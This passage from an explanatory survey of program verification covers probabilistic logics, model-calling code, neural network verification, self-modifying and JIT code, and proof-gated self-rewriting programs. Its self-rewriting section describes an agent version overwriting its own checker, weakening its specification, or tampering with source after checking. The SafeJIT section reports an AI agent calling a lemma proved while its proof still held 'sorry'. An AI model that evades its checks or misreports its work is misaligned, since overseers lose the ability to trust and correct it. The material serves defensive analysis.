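wp(C1; C2, f)                    =  wp(C1, wp(C2, f))
wp(if B then C1 else C2, f)      =  [B] × wp(C1, f) + [not B] × wp(C2, f)
wp(C1 with probability p,
   otherwise C2, f)              =  p × wp(C1, f) + (1 − p) × wp(C2, f)
```

Take a program that tries something twice:

```
ok := true with probability 0.9, otherwise ok := false;
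if not ok then
    ok := true with probability 0.9, otherwise ok := false
```

To find the probability of failure, one works backwards from [not ok]. The second attempt gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The program makes that attempt only if the first one failed, so the whole `if` statement gives 0.1 × [not ok]. The first line then gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The specification "fails with probability at most 1%" is the inequality wp(C, [not ok]) ≤ 0.01.

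Runs that never finish add nothing to the average, so an endless loop has failure probability 0. It is therefore better to prove that the program succeeds with probability at least 0.99. *Aiming Low Is Harder* (2019) covers why lower bounds like this are harder to prove for loops. To prove an upper bound, it is enough to find an expectation that is at least f when the loop stops and that no pass increases on average. Reversing both requirements doesn't give a lower bound. For `while true do skip`, the constant 1 meets the reversed requirements, but the probability of finishing is 0.

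Some choices, such as what a user types, have no known probability. For these, *Quantitative Separation Logic* (2018) takes the lowest average over all possible choices, which suits a guarantee of success. *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) takes the highest, which suits a limit on failures.

*Differential privacy* requires that changing one person's record multiply the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor, usually written e^ε. Suppose a survey program records a yes-or-no answer correctly with probability 3/4 and otherwise reverses it. A recorded "yes" is then three times as likely from a person who said yes as from one who said no, so the factor is 3 and ε is about 1.1. In 2012 Gilles Barthe and colleagues published a relational Hoare logic, which compares two runs, whose triples include ε. Its rule for sequences adds the ε values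 of the two parts, so recording the same answer twice with fresh random choices gives a factor of 9.

### Letting the model return anything

Many programs now call a language model while they run. The model is a program too, but nobody has a useful contract for it. The safe way to prove something about the caller is to assume that the call may return any value at all:

{Q is true whatever value a has} a := model(request) {Q}

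Every guarantee then has to come from code that checks the reply. Suppose a model proposes refunds to customers:

```
a := model(request);
if 0 ≤ a and a ≤ limit then pay := a else pay := 0
```

With the precondition limit ≥ 0, one can prove the postcondition 0 ≤ pay ≤ limit, because the program pays a if a is in range and 0 otherwise. The proof stays valid if the company changes models or a customer writes a request designed to manipulate the model. It assumes that the call to the model only returns a value. A model that can also use tools may change other parts of the state, and those changes need their own checks.

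This treatment makes no use of the model's ability, so every proved triple would remain true if a random number generator replaced the model. No proof of this kind can exclude the possibility that a customer who is owed 40 gets nothing or the full limit.

How much a triple can guarantee about a call to a learned model depends on how well code can check the model's answer. If the program asks for a factor of a large number, one division shows whether the answer is right. Code can check a proposed route for missing roads, but showing that the route is the shortest takes about as much work as finding the shortest route. If the program asks whether a message is polite, the only check may be to ask a person or another model.

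Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent programs call a model. Of the model outputs, 48% decide what the program does next or are executed. STORM, a research assistant, prompts a model to judge whether a user's topic is appropriate and to start its reply with "Yes." or "No." But the code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval. An attempt to prove that the code approves a topic only if the reply is "Yes." would fail, with "no" as a counterexample. Checking for "Yes." instead would fix the code, but the model could still answer "Yes." for an inappropriate topic.

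Developers often put such requirements into the prompt instead. Of the constraints that Weng's team found in prompts, 67% were only requests to the model. A request can make a bad reply less likely, but it can't serve as a premise in a proof. A proof can use a check in the code, or the fact that the model never had access to a certain tool.

The team also gave AI agents a description of each call's purpose, but not the code, and had them work out which constraints the call needed. Although 82% of the call sites had checks before and after the call, only 5.3% met all of these constraints. Human reviewers checked the agents' lists, but the exact figure still depends on what the agents considered necessary. The run-time tests are harder to dispute. The team identified 60 ways in which a missing check could do harm, triggered 38 of them, and stopped all 38 by enforcing the missing constraint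 in code.

### Using an error rate

If no check can settle whether a model's reply is right, one can measure how often the model is wrong and calculate the probability of an error over many calls. If it errs in 0.1% of calls and the errors are independent, the probability that 1,000 calls contain no error is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the probability of at least one error is about 63%. Reducing that to below 1% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000.

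Independence is a strong assumption. Without it, the probability that a run contains an error could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100% for the same error rate. It is lowest when all the errors fall in the same few runs, for instance because one confusing document appears in every prompt in those runs, and highest when every run contains exactly one error. Retrying also helps less than the calculation with two attempts suggests, because a model that misreads a prompt once may well misread it again.

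A measured rate also applies only to inputs like those in the test. An attacker will look for inputs on which the model fails every time. For code that faces attackers, it is therefore often more realistic to assume that the model may return anything.

### Neural networks as programs

One can also try to prove something about the model itself. A simple neural network is a short program without loops that multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero (ReLU). As with other programs, its contract consists of a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which each task consists of a network, such a contract and a time limit.

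The oldest benchmark, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), is ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. The inputs are five measurements such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and the output is one of five recommendations. A typical triple is

{the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching}
advice := N(measurements)
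{advice is not "clear of conflict"}

The precondition gives a range of values for each measurement. Pilots can understand such a triple because they understand the measurements. For a network that recognises traffic signs, the desired precondition is "the picture shows a stop sign", but nobody can write that as a condition on pixels, which is why a network is needed.

*Local robustness* avoids this problem by starting from one picture x₀ whose class c is known:

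{every pixel of x is within ε of x₀}
y := N(x)
{y gives class c the highest score}

The range covers an enormous number of pictures, but they all look almost the same. A photograph of another stop sign is normally outside the range, so the triple doesn't apply to it.

The ReLU operations make the proof difficult. For example, suppose a tiny network computes y = relu(x) + relu(−x), with the precondition −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the postcondition y ≤ 1.5. Each term is between 0 and 1, so a quick estimate gives y ≤ 2, which is too weak to prove the postcondition. But the two terms can't both be positive. Splitting the inputs at 0 makes one term zero in each half, so y ≤ 1 and the proof succeeds. The best tools in the competition combine such estimates with splitting, a method called *branch and bound*. Each additional ReLU whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases.

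*Global robustness* is meant to hold for all inputs, not only those near chosen pictures. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this property relates several uses of the network, so a condition on one output can't express it. One version requires that any two inputs within ε of each other give outputs within δ of each other. Requiring the same class for all similar inputs would be too strict, because two classes have to meet somewhere, so *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) requires it only where the network is confident about one of the two inputs. The same form can express the fairness requirement that changing only a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex, must not change a confident decision. The successor to the competition's older specification language, released in 2026, can express properties that use a network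 more than once, which the older language couldn't.

### How large a network one can verify

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the competition's main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Organisers and participants choose tasks that the tools have some chance of finishing, so this isn't a success rate for networks in general. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters, and the image classifiers for the CIFAR-100 collection have up to 3.8 million. The largest network had 138 million parameters but only 18 tasks, some of which varied a single pixel. Developers had shrunk two image classifiers built as transformers, the design behind language models, to at most 76,000 parameters to make verification possible.

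Training a network to be provable also costs accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report figures for six such classifiers, including these two for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes:

| Largest change to each colour value (scale 0–255) | Correct on the original picture | Proved correct for all permitted changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Ordinary classifiers get well over 95% of these pictures right.

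The verifiers are part of the trusted base. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, vibecheck, wasn't among them, although its developers had created it in two months with Claude Code. Many tools also calculate as if networks used exact real numbers, but computers round, and rounding can change the answer near the boundary between two classes. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

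Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, instead used Dafny to verify the code that checks a network's answers. Their program runs alongside the network and certifies an answer only if no small change to the input could alter it. They showed that earlier, unverified certifiers could be made to certify answers that weren't robust. One cause was the use of *power iteration*, a standard way of estimating how much a layer can magnify a difference in its input. Power iteration approaches the true value from below, but certification requires an upper bound.

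Results for language models, even small ones, are far more limited. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines whether GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, still predicts the same next token (roughly a word or part of one) after tiny changes to the numbers that represent its input. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. These results aren't proofs, because the method relies on a safety factor that the researchers raised until tests no longer found wrong certificates.

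*BEAVER* (2025) calculates guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt passes a check. It explores possible responses token by token and adds up their probabilities. If the passing responses found so far have a total probability of 0.90 and the failing ones 0.04, the true probability of passing is between 0.90 and 0.96, and further search narrows the gap. Such a bound could replace a measured error rate in a calculation with expectations. But each bound applies to only one prompt, so a program that inserts a user's text into its prompt would need a new calculation for every text.

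## Code that changes while it runs

Hoare's rules assume that a program's text stays the same while the program runs. The following program breaks this assumption. It occupies three memory cells, each holding one instruction. [101] means the contents of cell 101, and an instruction in quotation marks means the number that encodes it.

```
100:  [101] := "x := 2"
101:  x := 1
102:  stop
```

An ordinary proof treats the two statements separately. The store to cell 101 doesn't involve x, so {true} [101] := "x := 2" {true} is true. The assignment rule gives {true} x := 1 {x = 1}. The sequence rule then combines them:

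{true} [101] := "x := 2"; x := 1 {x = 1}

On the machine, however, the store overwrites cell 101 before the processor reaches it. The processor then fetches x := 2 from that cell, and the program stops with x = 2.

Both premises are true, so the sequence rule is at fault. The usual argument for the rule is that C2 starts in the state where C1 ends. This assumes that C1 leaves C2's code unchanged, but here C1 replaces it. The same gap affects any proof about a program that loads, decrypts or generates instructions and then runs them.

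### Instructions as data

In 2007 Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg published a Hoare-style logic that treats instructions as ordinary data in memory instead of as fixed program text. It builds on separation logic, in which conditions also specify which memory the code owns. An instruction may run only if the precondition gives the code ownership of the memory cell that contains it.

Myreen, in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, used a simpler notation for this idea in 2010. In a shortened form of it, with pc for the address of the next instruction, the rule for x := 2 is

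{pc = a ∗ a ↦ "x := 2" ∗ x = −} ∅ {pc = a + 1 ∗ a ↦ "x := 2" ∗ x = 2}

The symbol ∅ means that there is no separate program text, because the instruction is now part of the state. The overwriting program then goes through these states:

| | pc | Cell 100 | Cell 101 | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | [101] := "x := 2" | x := 1 | any value |
| After one step | 101 | [101] := "x := 2" | x := 2 | any value |
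| After two steps | 102 | [101] := "x := 2" | x := 2 | 2 |

The store instruction must own cell 101 to write to it, and its postcondition gives the cell's new contents. The rule for x := 1 no longer applies, because the condition 101 ↦ "x := 1" no longer holds. Only the rule for x := 2 applies, and it yields x = 2.

If the store instead writes to cell 200, which contains data, its triple mentions only cells 100 and 200. The frame rule lets us add 101 ↦ "x := 1" to both conditions, so the store leaves that instruction unchanged and the program ends with x = 1. This step fails if the target is 101, because 101 ↦ − ∗ 101 ↦ "x := 1" would require two separate cells with the same address. With the frame rule, we prove at each step that the code needed later is still there, instead of assuming that the program text is fixed. If the target is a pointer p, we have to prove that p isn't 101.

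Cai, Shao and Vaynberg proved their logic sound in the proof assistant Coq. The logic covers only partial correctness. According to Myreen, they verified many small programs for MIPS and 16-bit x86 processors. Some of these programs generate code at run time, but none is a complete just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which translates a program into machine code while running it. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code*, a later paper, describes an automatic analyser, also proved correct in Coq, that extracts memory-safety properties from machine code. Its developers ran it on several of Cai, Shao and Vaynberg's 2007 programs.

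Machine code poses another problem for triples, even if it never modifies itself. Jensen, Benton and Kennedy, in *High-Level Separation Logic for Low-Level Code*, point out that a processor runs until it faults or loses power, so there is no natural point to check a postcondition. Machine code can also have several entry points and exits. Their basic statement therefore has only a precondition, P, and means that running from a given address is safe in any state that satisfies P. They recover triples from such statements, so the triple for the overwriting program becomes "if it is safe to continue from cell 102 whenever x = 2, then it is safe to start from cell 100".

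### When the processor has an old copy

The proof of x = 2 can still be wrong on real hardware because the 2007 logic does not model the *instruction cache*, where processors keep copies of recently fetched instructions. If the cache already contains the old x := 1 when the store changes cell 101, the processor may run the old copy, and x ends up as 1.

Myreen's model of x86 processors includes an instruction cache. Ordinary reads and writes use memory, while the processor fetches an instruction from the cache if there is a copy there. Before each instruction, the cache may reload any set of addresses from memory or discard its copies of them. A memory cell counts as *accurate* if the cache has no copy of it or the copy is up to date. In his triples, code is data that is accurate and that the processor is allowed to execute.

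A store can make a cell inaccurate, so newly written instructions start out as data. Intel's manual allows a program to run modified code after a jump, but doesn't make clear which kinds of jump are enough. Myreen assumed as little as possible, namely that a jump to an address held in a register clears the cache. His rule for this jump turns data in the precondition into code in the postcondition. One can use it to repair the example:

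```
100:  [102] := "x := 2"
101:  jump to the address in r
102:  x := 1
```

If r contains 102, the store puts "x := 2" in cell 102 as data. We can prove x = 2 only because the jump then turns that data into code.

Myreen used this logic to verify two JIT compilers for a small language with eight instructions. The first translates the whole program before running it, and the second translates code only when a run reaches it. In the second compiler's output, each branch initially calls the code generator, which translates the code at the branch's destination and overwrites the call with a direct jump to the result. For the first compiler, the final theorem is a total-correctness triple: if the source program finishes with a certain stack of numbers, so does the translated one, given enough memory. Even without optimisations, the generated code took 0.13 seconds to find the greatest common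 divisor of 2 and 200,000,000 by repeated subtraction, about as long as a compiled C program.

*Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026) extends Picinae, a platform for analysing machine code in Rocq (formerly Coq), to programs that change parts of their own instructions, such as the 1 in x := 1. It could be used to verify hot patchers, which repair software without restarting it. Smocq is a student research project presented as a conference poster. So far it has a detailed proof for a toy program and a proof sketch for a realistic hot patcher. Buzzetti calls it the first way to prove arbitrary properties of real self-modifying code with a small trusted base, although Myreen's triples also describe code byte by byte.

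### Programs that arrive as text

In all these proofs, the instructions that the program will write are known in advance. When a program passes a string to `eval`, a function that runs text as code, the text may come from a user or a language model, so it can't be written into a precondition beforehand. If the text must follow a known grammar, one can try to prove a triple for every program the grammar allows.

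Kim, Nagy and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics of Sets of Programs*, show how hard this is with a tiny grammar:

```
W ::= while x < E do x := x + 1
E ::= 0 | E + 2
```

It generates one loop for each even bound (0, 2, 4 and so on). If x starts at 0, each loop stops when x reaches its bound, so the final x is always even. This is easy to prove for any single loop, but Kim's team knew of no earlier method for proving it for all of them together.

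To see the difficulty, look at what the loop conditions return for different values of x:

| Condition | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | false | false | false | false |
| x < 2 | true | true | false | false |
| x < 4 | true | true | true | true |
| further even bounds | true | true | true | true |

The obvious way to extend triples to a set of programs is to record, for each starting state, which results some program in the set can produce. This keeps the values in each column but loses which row each value came from. Every column contains both "true" and "false", so the record doesn't rule out the loop using x < 2 on its first pass and x < 0 on its second, and stopping at x = 1.

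More careful reasoning about the columns can't help. If the grammar also allowed odd bounds, the columns would contain exactly the same values, but the loop `while x < 1` would end with x = 1. A rule that uses only the columns therefore can't prove that x is even for the first grammar without also "proving" it for the second, where it is false. Kim and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that no complete set of rules exists for such triples if rules for loops may use only triples about the conditions and the bodies. The simple record is enough for programs without loops.

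Their complete logic keeps the rows by using conditions that describe lists of states. A triple then describes what can happen when the same program runs on every state in a list. For the list x = 0, x = 1, the conditions above return either "false, false" or "true, true". Stopping at 1 would require "true, false", which no row contains. In general, a loop that stops at an odd number k needs a condition that is true at k − 1 and false at k, and only the bound k provides one. The lists can be of any length because a loop can make any number of passes. Kim's team proves that a complete logic of this kind must track at least this much information, and that tracking this much is enough.

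Proving a triple about the interpreter that runs the text, which is a single fixed program, does not by itself remove the need for sets of programs. The interpreter takes the text t and the state x as inputs, and a precondition that restricts each separately is not enough. After one pass through a loop, the interpreter calls itself with the same t and a new x that depends on what t does, so the precondition for that call must relate the text to its effects. Kim's team shows that every interpreter that calls itself in this way has the same problem, unless it also works on lists of states.

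A Hoare triple can guarantee little about an agent that runs whatever a language model writes. If the model can write any program, every final state that a postcondition excludes can be reached by some program. Developers have to restrict the programs by permitting only a small language, blocking access to important memory, or requiring a proof with each program, as in proof-carrying code.

### SafeJIT

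A JIT compiler is an easier case because the code it runs comes from a known generator. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine with a JIT compiler, and a Lean proof that the finished executables never crash on any JavaScript program.

Browsers use JIT compilers to make JavaScript much faster, but attackers can choose the programs that these compilers translate. Ebner cites a Microsoft finding that about 45% of the catalogued vulnerabilities since 2019 in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, were related to its JIT compilers. Apple's Lockdown Mode, for people at high risk of attack, turns off JIT compilation by default.

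Much of the danger comes from *speculation*. JavaScript variables have no fixed types, so a + b can add numbers or join strings. SafeJIT first interprets a function and records which types occur. After 200 calls or 200 loop iterations, it compiles the function for those types. If a and b have always been small integers, the compiled code checks that they still are, adds them with a fast instruction and checks for overflow. When such a check, called a *guard*, fails, the engine *deoptimises*, meaning it returns to the interpreter at the same point in the program. To save time, the compiler also removes guards it classifies as redundant. If it removes one that was needed, the program may treat a number as a memory address, a typical first step in an attack.

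Ebner's theorem covers the complete executables for two processor designs, RISC-V and x86-64. In the model of a Linux process, a crash is a state with no next step. This applies if the program

- executes an illegal instruction,
- accesses memory that doesn't exist or that it may not use in that way,
- runs code from memory that isn't marked executable,
- makes a malformed system call, or
- on RISC-V, runs an instruction that has changed since the last time the program cleared the instruction cache.

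The theorem is that for any command-line arguments and any file system, in every state the process can reach, it either has exited or can take another step. The JavaScript program is a file named on the command line, so the theorem covers all JavaScript programs. The theorem has a precondition, which describes the process just after Linux starts it, but no postcondition.

The trusted base includes the models of the processor and the Linux process and, on x86-64, the script that extracts the program's bytes from the executable file. The C compiler doesn't have to be trusted, because the proof is about the executables.

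### How generated code becomes runnable

SafeJIT's logic treats an instruction as a *persistent* resource. Once a persistent condition holds, it holds for the rest of the run, and one can copy it into as many proofs as needed. The condition 101 ↦ "x := 1" in the overwriting example is not persistent, so a store could use it up.

This is sound because SafeJIT never changes code that it has made executable. On RISC-V, new code goes through these steps:

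1. The compiler writes the code into an ordinary buffer.
2. It asks Linux for new pages of memory that it can read and write, and copies the code there.
3. It has Linux make the pages readable and executable but no longer writable.
4. It has Linux clear the instruction cache, and discards the code if this fails.

In the model, every store marks the bytes it writes as dirty, and a process that fetches a dirty byte has no next step. Only a successful request to Linux to clear the cache removes the marks. A matching rule in the logic supplies evidence that the bytes are clean, and any proof that the address holds a runnable instruction needs this evidence. The model omits the marks on x86-64, because a single thread there always fetches its own latest writes.

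SafeJIT creates code while it runs but never overwrites any, unlike Myreen's second compiler. This simplifies the proof but wastes some memory, because the engine never frees compiled code, even after a guard has failed and it has stopped using that code. The waste is limited because, by default, a function stays interpreted after eight deoptimisations.

### Proving every possible output safe

The generated code depends on the JavaScript program and on the recorded types, and an attacker controls both. Ebner's proof splits the problem into two parts and uses a version of the JIT compiler written as a function in Lean.

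One part proves that this Lean function produces only safe code. For every well-formed program and every record of types, the code is safe at any address, from its start and from every point where the interpreter may enter it. The proof covers the generated code piece by piece, with a lemma for each kind of operation and each way of compiling it. The lemma for integer addition shows that, from a state in which all variables hold valid values, the emitted instructions lead either to another such state or, if a guard fails, to a state from which the interpreter can continue. The proof treats backward jumps as Hoare logic treats recursive calls. It may assume that the code at the destination is safe, because reaching it takes at least one more instruction.

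The second part proves that the real compiler's machine code writes exactly the instructions that the Lean function returns. A mistake in the Lean function therefore can't make the theorem false, but it would make this part impossible to prove. To find such mistakes early, tests compared the outputs of the Lean function and the real compiler on every function compiled in the test suite.

Restricting the proof to safety made it smaller. Suppose the compiler wrongly infers that a value is an integer and drops the guard. The compiled code then calculates with meaningless bits, but it marks the result as an integer, so later code won't use it as an address. The proof therefore needs no facts about which values are integers, but it does need facts about which values are arrays, because the compiled code reads an array's length and address without a further check.

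For a similar reason, nobody had to verify the analysis that guesses the types of variables in a loop. Compiled code checks the guesses when it enters the loop, and a wrong guess only sends the program back to the interpreter.

A compiler that always gave up would also satisfy a theorem about never crashing. Ebner's measurements show that this compiler does produce code, which ran between 2 and 25 times as fast as the interpreter on four small benchmarks, though the RISC-V times come from an emulator.

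### Mistakes in the model

Before the proof started, developers had tested the engine against Node.js, a standard JavaScript system, and with about 200 hostile inputs. Two more bugs surfaced during verification. In both cases the engine had passed the proof at first, because the model of the machine contained the same mistaken assumption as the code.

The first model had no instruction cache. SafeJIT called Linux to clear the cache but didn't check whether the call succeeded, so if it failed, the processor could run old instructions. In the second case, the engine stored memory addresses in 48 bits, and the model relied on Linux always supplying low addresses. On some RISC-V systems, Linux can supply addresses of up to 56 bits. The engine would have truncated the longer ones and accessed the wrong memory.

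Ebner found both problems by asking an agent based on a different AI model to look for unrealistic assumptions. After he had the machine model corrected, the proofs failed where the code needed a fix. The engine now checks the reply and rejects high addresses.

The tools that generate the models also had bugs. One tool left out a pair of parentheses, which made every floating-point register in the RISC-V model eight bits wide.

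### Half a million lines in four weeks

AI agents running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the engine, the models and the proofs, with Ebner as their only human guide. The project took four weeks and produced about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of Lean, or roughly 75 lines of Lean for each line of C. Scripts generated about 70,000 of the Lean lines. For the x86-64 version, one agent wrote the specifications and assigned the proofs to other agents, usually about six at a time. The agents could work on separate proofs in parallel because a proof about one function uses only the contracts of the functions it calls.

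Ebner wrote about 180 prompts, 68 of which essentially told the agent to continue. A few others changed the project's direction. On the fifth day he noticed that the agent wasn't using separation logic, and it then had to convert about 28,000 lines of proof. He also reports that an agent once described a lemma as proved although its proof still contained the placeholder `sorry`. He regularly made short checks for `sorry`, unexpected axioms, and changes to the theorem.

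These checks can't show that the theorem is strong enough. Nobody proved that SafeJIT follows the JavaScript standard, so it may give wrong answers. A program that loops forever also counts as safe. The theorem even allows a store that damages the wrong array, as long as the memory is writable. According to Ebner, invariants inside the proof exclude such stores, but they aren't part of the theorem, so anyone who wants this guarantee has to study them. The model doesn't cover attacks through timing or speculative execution.

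When the paper appeared, the engine and its proofs weren't public, so outsiders could not run Lean on them or inspect the model of Linux. An AI agent also wrote the paper, using the project's files and session logs. Ebner plans to release everything as open source, but until then readers have to rely on his account for both the theorem and the effort involved.

### Other verified JIT compilers

Ebner compares SafeJIT with earlier systems, including these:

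| System | What the proof covers | What it proves | Speculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jitawa | a complete Lisp system with a JIT compiler, in x86-64 machine code | correct results | none |
| Jitterbug | Linux's JIT compilers for eBPF, one instruction at a time | correct translation | none |
| Icarus | generators of short pieces of fast code in Firefox's JavaScript engine | safety | guards, with a return to slower general code |
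| CoreJIT | a JIT compiler written in Coq, with a verified back end | correct results | guards and deoptimisation |
| SafeJIT | two complete executables and all the code they generate | no crashes | guards and deoptimisation |

The closest earlier proof about a whole system of this kind is for Jitawa, which Myreen and Jared Davis published in 2011. Its theorem is stronger than SafeJIT's because it covers the results of Lisp programs. But Jitawa compiles each function before running it, so it does not record types, use guards or fall back to an interpreter.

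Jitterbug and Icarus apply to software in wide use. Jitterbug's developers found many bugs in the compilers for eBPF programs, which are small programs that users load into the Linux kernel. eBPF has no dynamic types, so those compilers don't need to speculate. Icarus does handle guards on JavaScript types, and its developers put the code it generates back into Firefox. However, it covers only one component and relies on a model of the layer that turns that component's output into machine code. When one of its guards fails, the engine takes a slower route, whereas SafeJIT has to rebuild the interpreter's whole state.

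CoreJIT's proof shows that speculation and deoptimisation preserve a program's meaning, which SafeJIT's theorem does not establish. But CoreJIT's proof assumes that the last step from assembly language to bytes in memory and the basic routines of its runtime are correct. None of the systems in Ebner's comparison has a proof that the complete executable of a speculating engine produces correct results. SafeJIT also lacks the kind of optimising compiler that browsers use for their most heavily used code, and Ebner expects verifying one to take considerably more work.

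## Programs that replace their own source

All the code that SafeJIT generates comes from one fixed compiler, so a single theorem can cover it. A self-rewriting program, such as a coding agent that edits its own source, also replaces the part that generates code, so somebody has to verify each new version before it runs.

The program can supply the proofs itself, as in proof-carrying code. Version n proposes the source of version n + 1, with a proof that the new source meets a specification S. A *gate* installs the new source only if a proof checker accepts the proof:

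```
while true do
    (new, proof) := run(code);
    if check(new, proof, S) then code := new
```

Here `code` is the source of the current version, and `run` executes it until it proposes a successor.

### Why every version meets S

The condition "code meets S" is a loop invariant:

{code meets S} body {code meets S}

`code` changes only if `check` returns true, in which case the proof is valid and the new source meets S. By induction, every version meets S if version 0 does. This holds wherever the proposals come from, even if a careless or hostile language model writes them. If `run` never returns, the old version keeps running, and it meets S too.

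The induction holds only if version 0 is correct, the checker is sound, and the rewrite cannot modify the gate, S or the trusted base. Any of these conditions can fail even when every individual proof is correct.

Suppose the specification S only forbids the agent from deleting files outside its work folder. Version 3 meets S because it deletes nothing, but while running it overwrites the checker with a function that always returns true. Version 4 will then pass the check whatever it does.

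Weakening S is harder to notice. Suppose S is the contract for the largest element of a list, "result ≥ every element, and result is in the list", and version 3 removes the second condition. Every existing proof stays valid, because a program that meets both conditions meets the first one, so rechecking them all would produce no error. Version 4 then returns the largest element plus 93, with a valid proof. Editing a definition that S uses has the same effect without changing the text of S.

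A gate can still allow S to change by replacing a precondition P and postcondition Q with P′ and Q′, if it receives a proof that P implies P′ and that Q′ implies Q. By the consequence rule, every program that meets the new contract also meets the old one. Removing half of Q fails this test, and so does a contradictory P′ (unless P was already contradictory).

The trusted base can fail without any change to the gate or S. For example, version 5 might leave a background process running that edits the new source file after the gate has checked it and before the machine starts it, so the text the gate verified never runs. Installing a different compiler could cause a similar failure.

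Developers can keep the gate, S, the compiler and `code` on a machine where the agent has no write access. They can also add to S the requirement that no version write to these files. The induction then covers this protection too, provided the model of the machine includes every way of changing the files.

S also applies to each version separately. If it lets a version spend up to $10, a hundred versions can spend $1,000. To limit the total, each version must pass on a record of the money spent so far, and S must forbid resetting that record.

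### Löb's theorem

A gate that never changes can't benefit from a faster checker or better proof methods. So suppose version 2 brings its own gate, and both gates accept proofs in the same theory T, for instance a standard set of axioms for arithmetic. Write Prov(φ) for "T proves φ". Version 1 may install version 2 only if it can prove that version 2 will install nothing that violates S. The attempt goes like this:

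1. Version 1 can't list the programs that version 2 will install. It knows only that version 2 will have a proof in T that each of them meets S.
2. To conclude that these programs really meet S, version 1 needs T to prove, for every program p, that Prov(p meets S) implies that p meets S.
3. *Löb's theorem*, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if T proves "Prov(φ) implies φ", then T proves φ.
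4. T would therefore prove that every program meets S, including one that deletes all the user's files.

A theory is useless for a gate if it proves this. A sound T therefore can't prove the statement in step 2 for all programs, so version 1 can't approve version 2 this way.

Löb's theorem applies to any theory that has machine-checkable proofs and enough arithmetic to describe them. It follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose such a theory T proves "Prov(φ) implies φ", and let T′ be T with the extra axiom "not φ". Then T′ proves that T doesn't prove φ. Adding "not φ" to T can't cause a contradiction unless T proves φ, so T′ proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T′ is then inconsistent. So "not φ" contradicts T, and T proves φ.

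Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying AI in 2013. In their paper, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they call agents that approve the construction of very similar agents *tiling* agents, because the result is a repeating pattern. They named the difficulty the Löbian obstacle. It stops version 1 from approving even an exact copy of itself by this route, so it is more basic than the familiar problem that some safe programs have no proof of safety. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't automatically remove the obstacle, because a version of the theorem holds for bounded proofs too.

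### Three replies

One reply is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T0 be arithmetic, let T1 be T0 plus the assumption that whatever T0 proves about programs is true, and so on. A gate that uses T5 can then approve a gate that uses T4. But after five replacements the gate uses T0, which can't prove that the conclusions of another T0 gate are true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to avoid this descent, though they considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

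Another reply gives up certainty. An agent that is 99% confident in T's theorems has not proved "Prov(φ) implies φ", so Löb's theorem does not let it derive φ. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not prove that such agents tile. *Understanding Trust* sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, using versions of *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen in advance. Such results first required a way for probabilistic agents to represent themselves, and Demski's 2024 post *Seeking Collaborators* credits Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein with the tools for this, called *reflective oracles*. All this work concerns idealised agents, and nobody can yet use it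 to approve or reject changes to real source code.

The most practical reply is for people to accept T for reasons outside T, much as they accept ordinary mathematics, and to carry out the induction themselves. A new checker then only has to be as strict as the original, and T can prove that it is.

### Milawa

Milawa is a theorem prover that replaces its own proof checker in exactly this way. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe its kernel, 1,700 lines of Lisp that contain a simple checker and a command called `switch`. The command installs a new checker if the user has already proved a *fidelity claim* about it:

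> If the new checker accepts a proof of φ, there is a proof of φ that the original checker accepts.

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a proof of the fidelity claim, because the claim is only about how two kinds of proof are related, not about whether φ is true. One can prove it by showing how to expand each new step into old ones. For example, the first replacement checker accepts the step from "A or B" to "B or A". The original has no such rule, but it accepts "not A or A" and has a *cut* rule that combines this with "A or B" to give "B or A". The new checker allows much shorter proofs but no new theorems.

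Milawa goes through ten replacements, from level 2 to level 11, and each checker checks the fidelity proof of the next. The claim always refers to the original checker, so errors can't build up from one level to the next. Davis and Myreen measured how much the stronger checkers help by building the same moderately difficult proof at each level. At level 1 the attempt failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. Some of the other results were:

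| Level | What the checker adds | Size of the proof (million pairs) | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 simple rules of logic | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 6 | splitting a goal into cases | 426 | 46 minutes |
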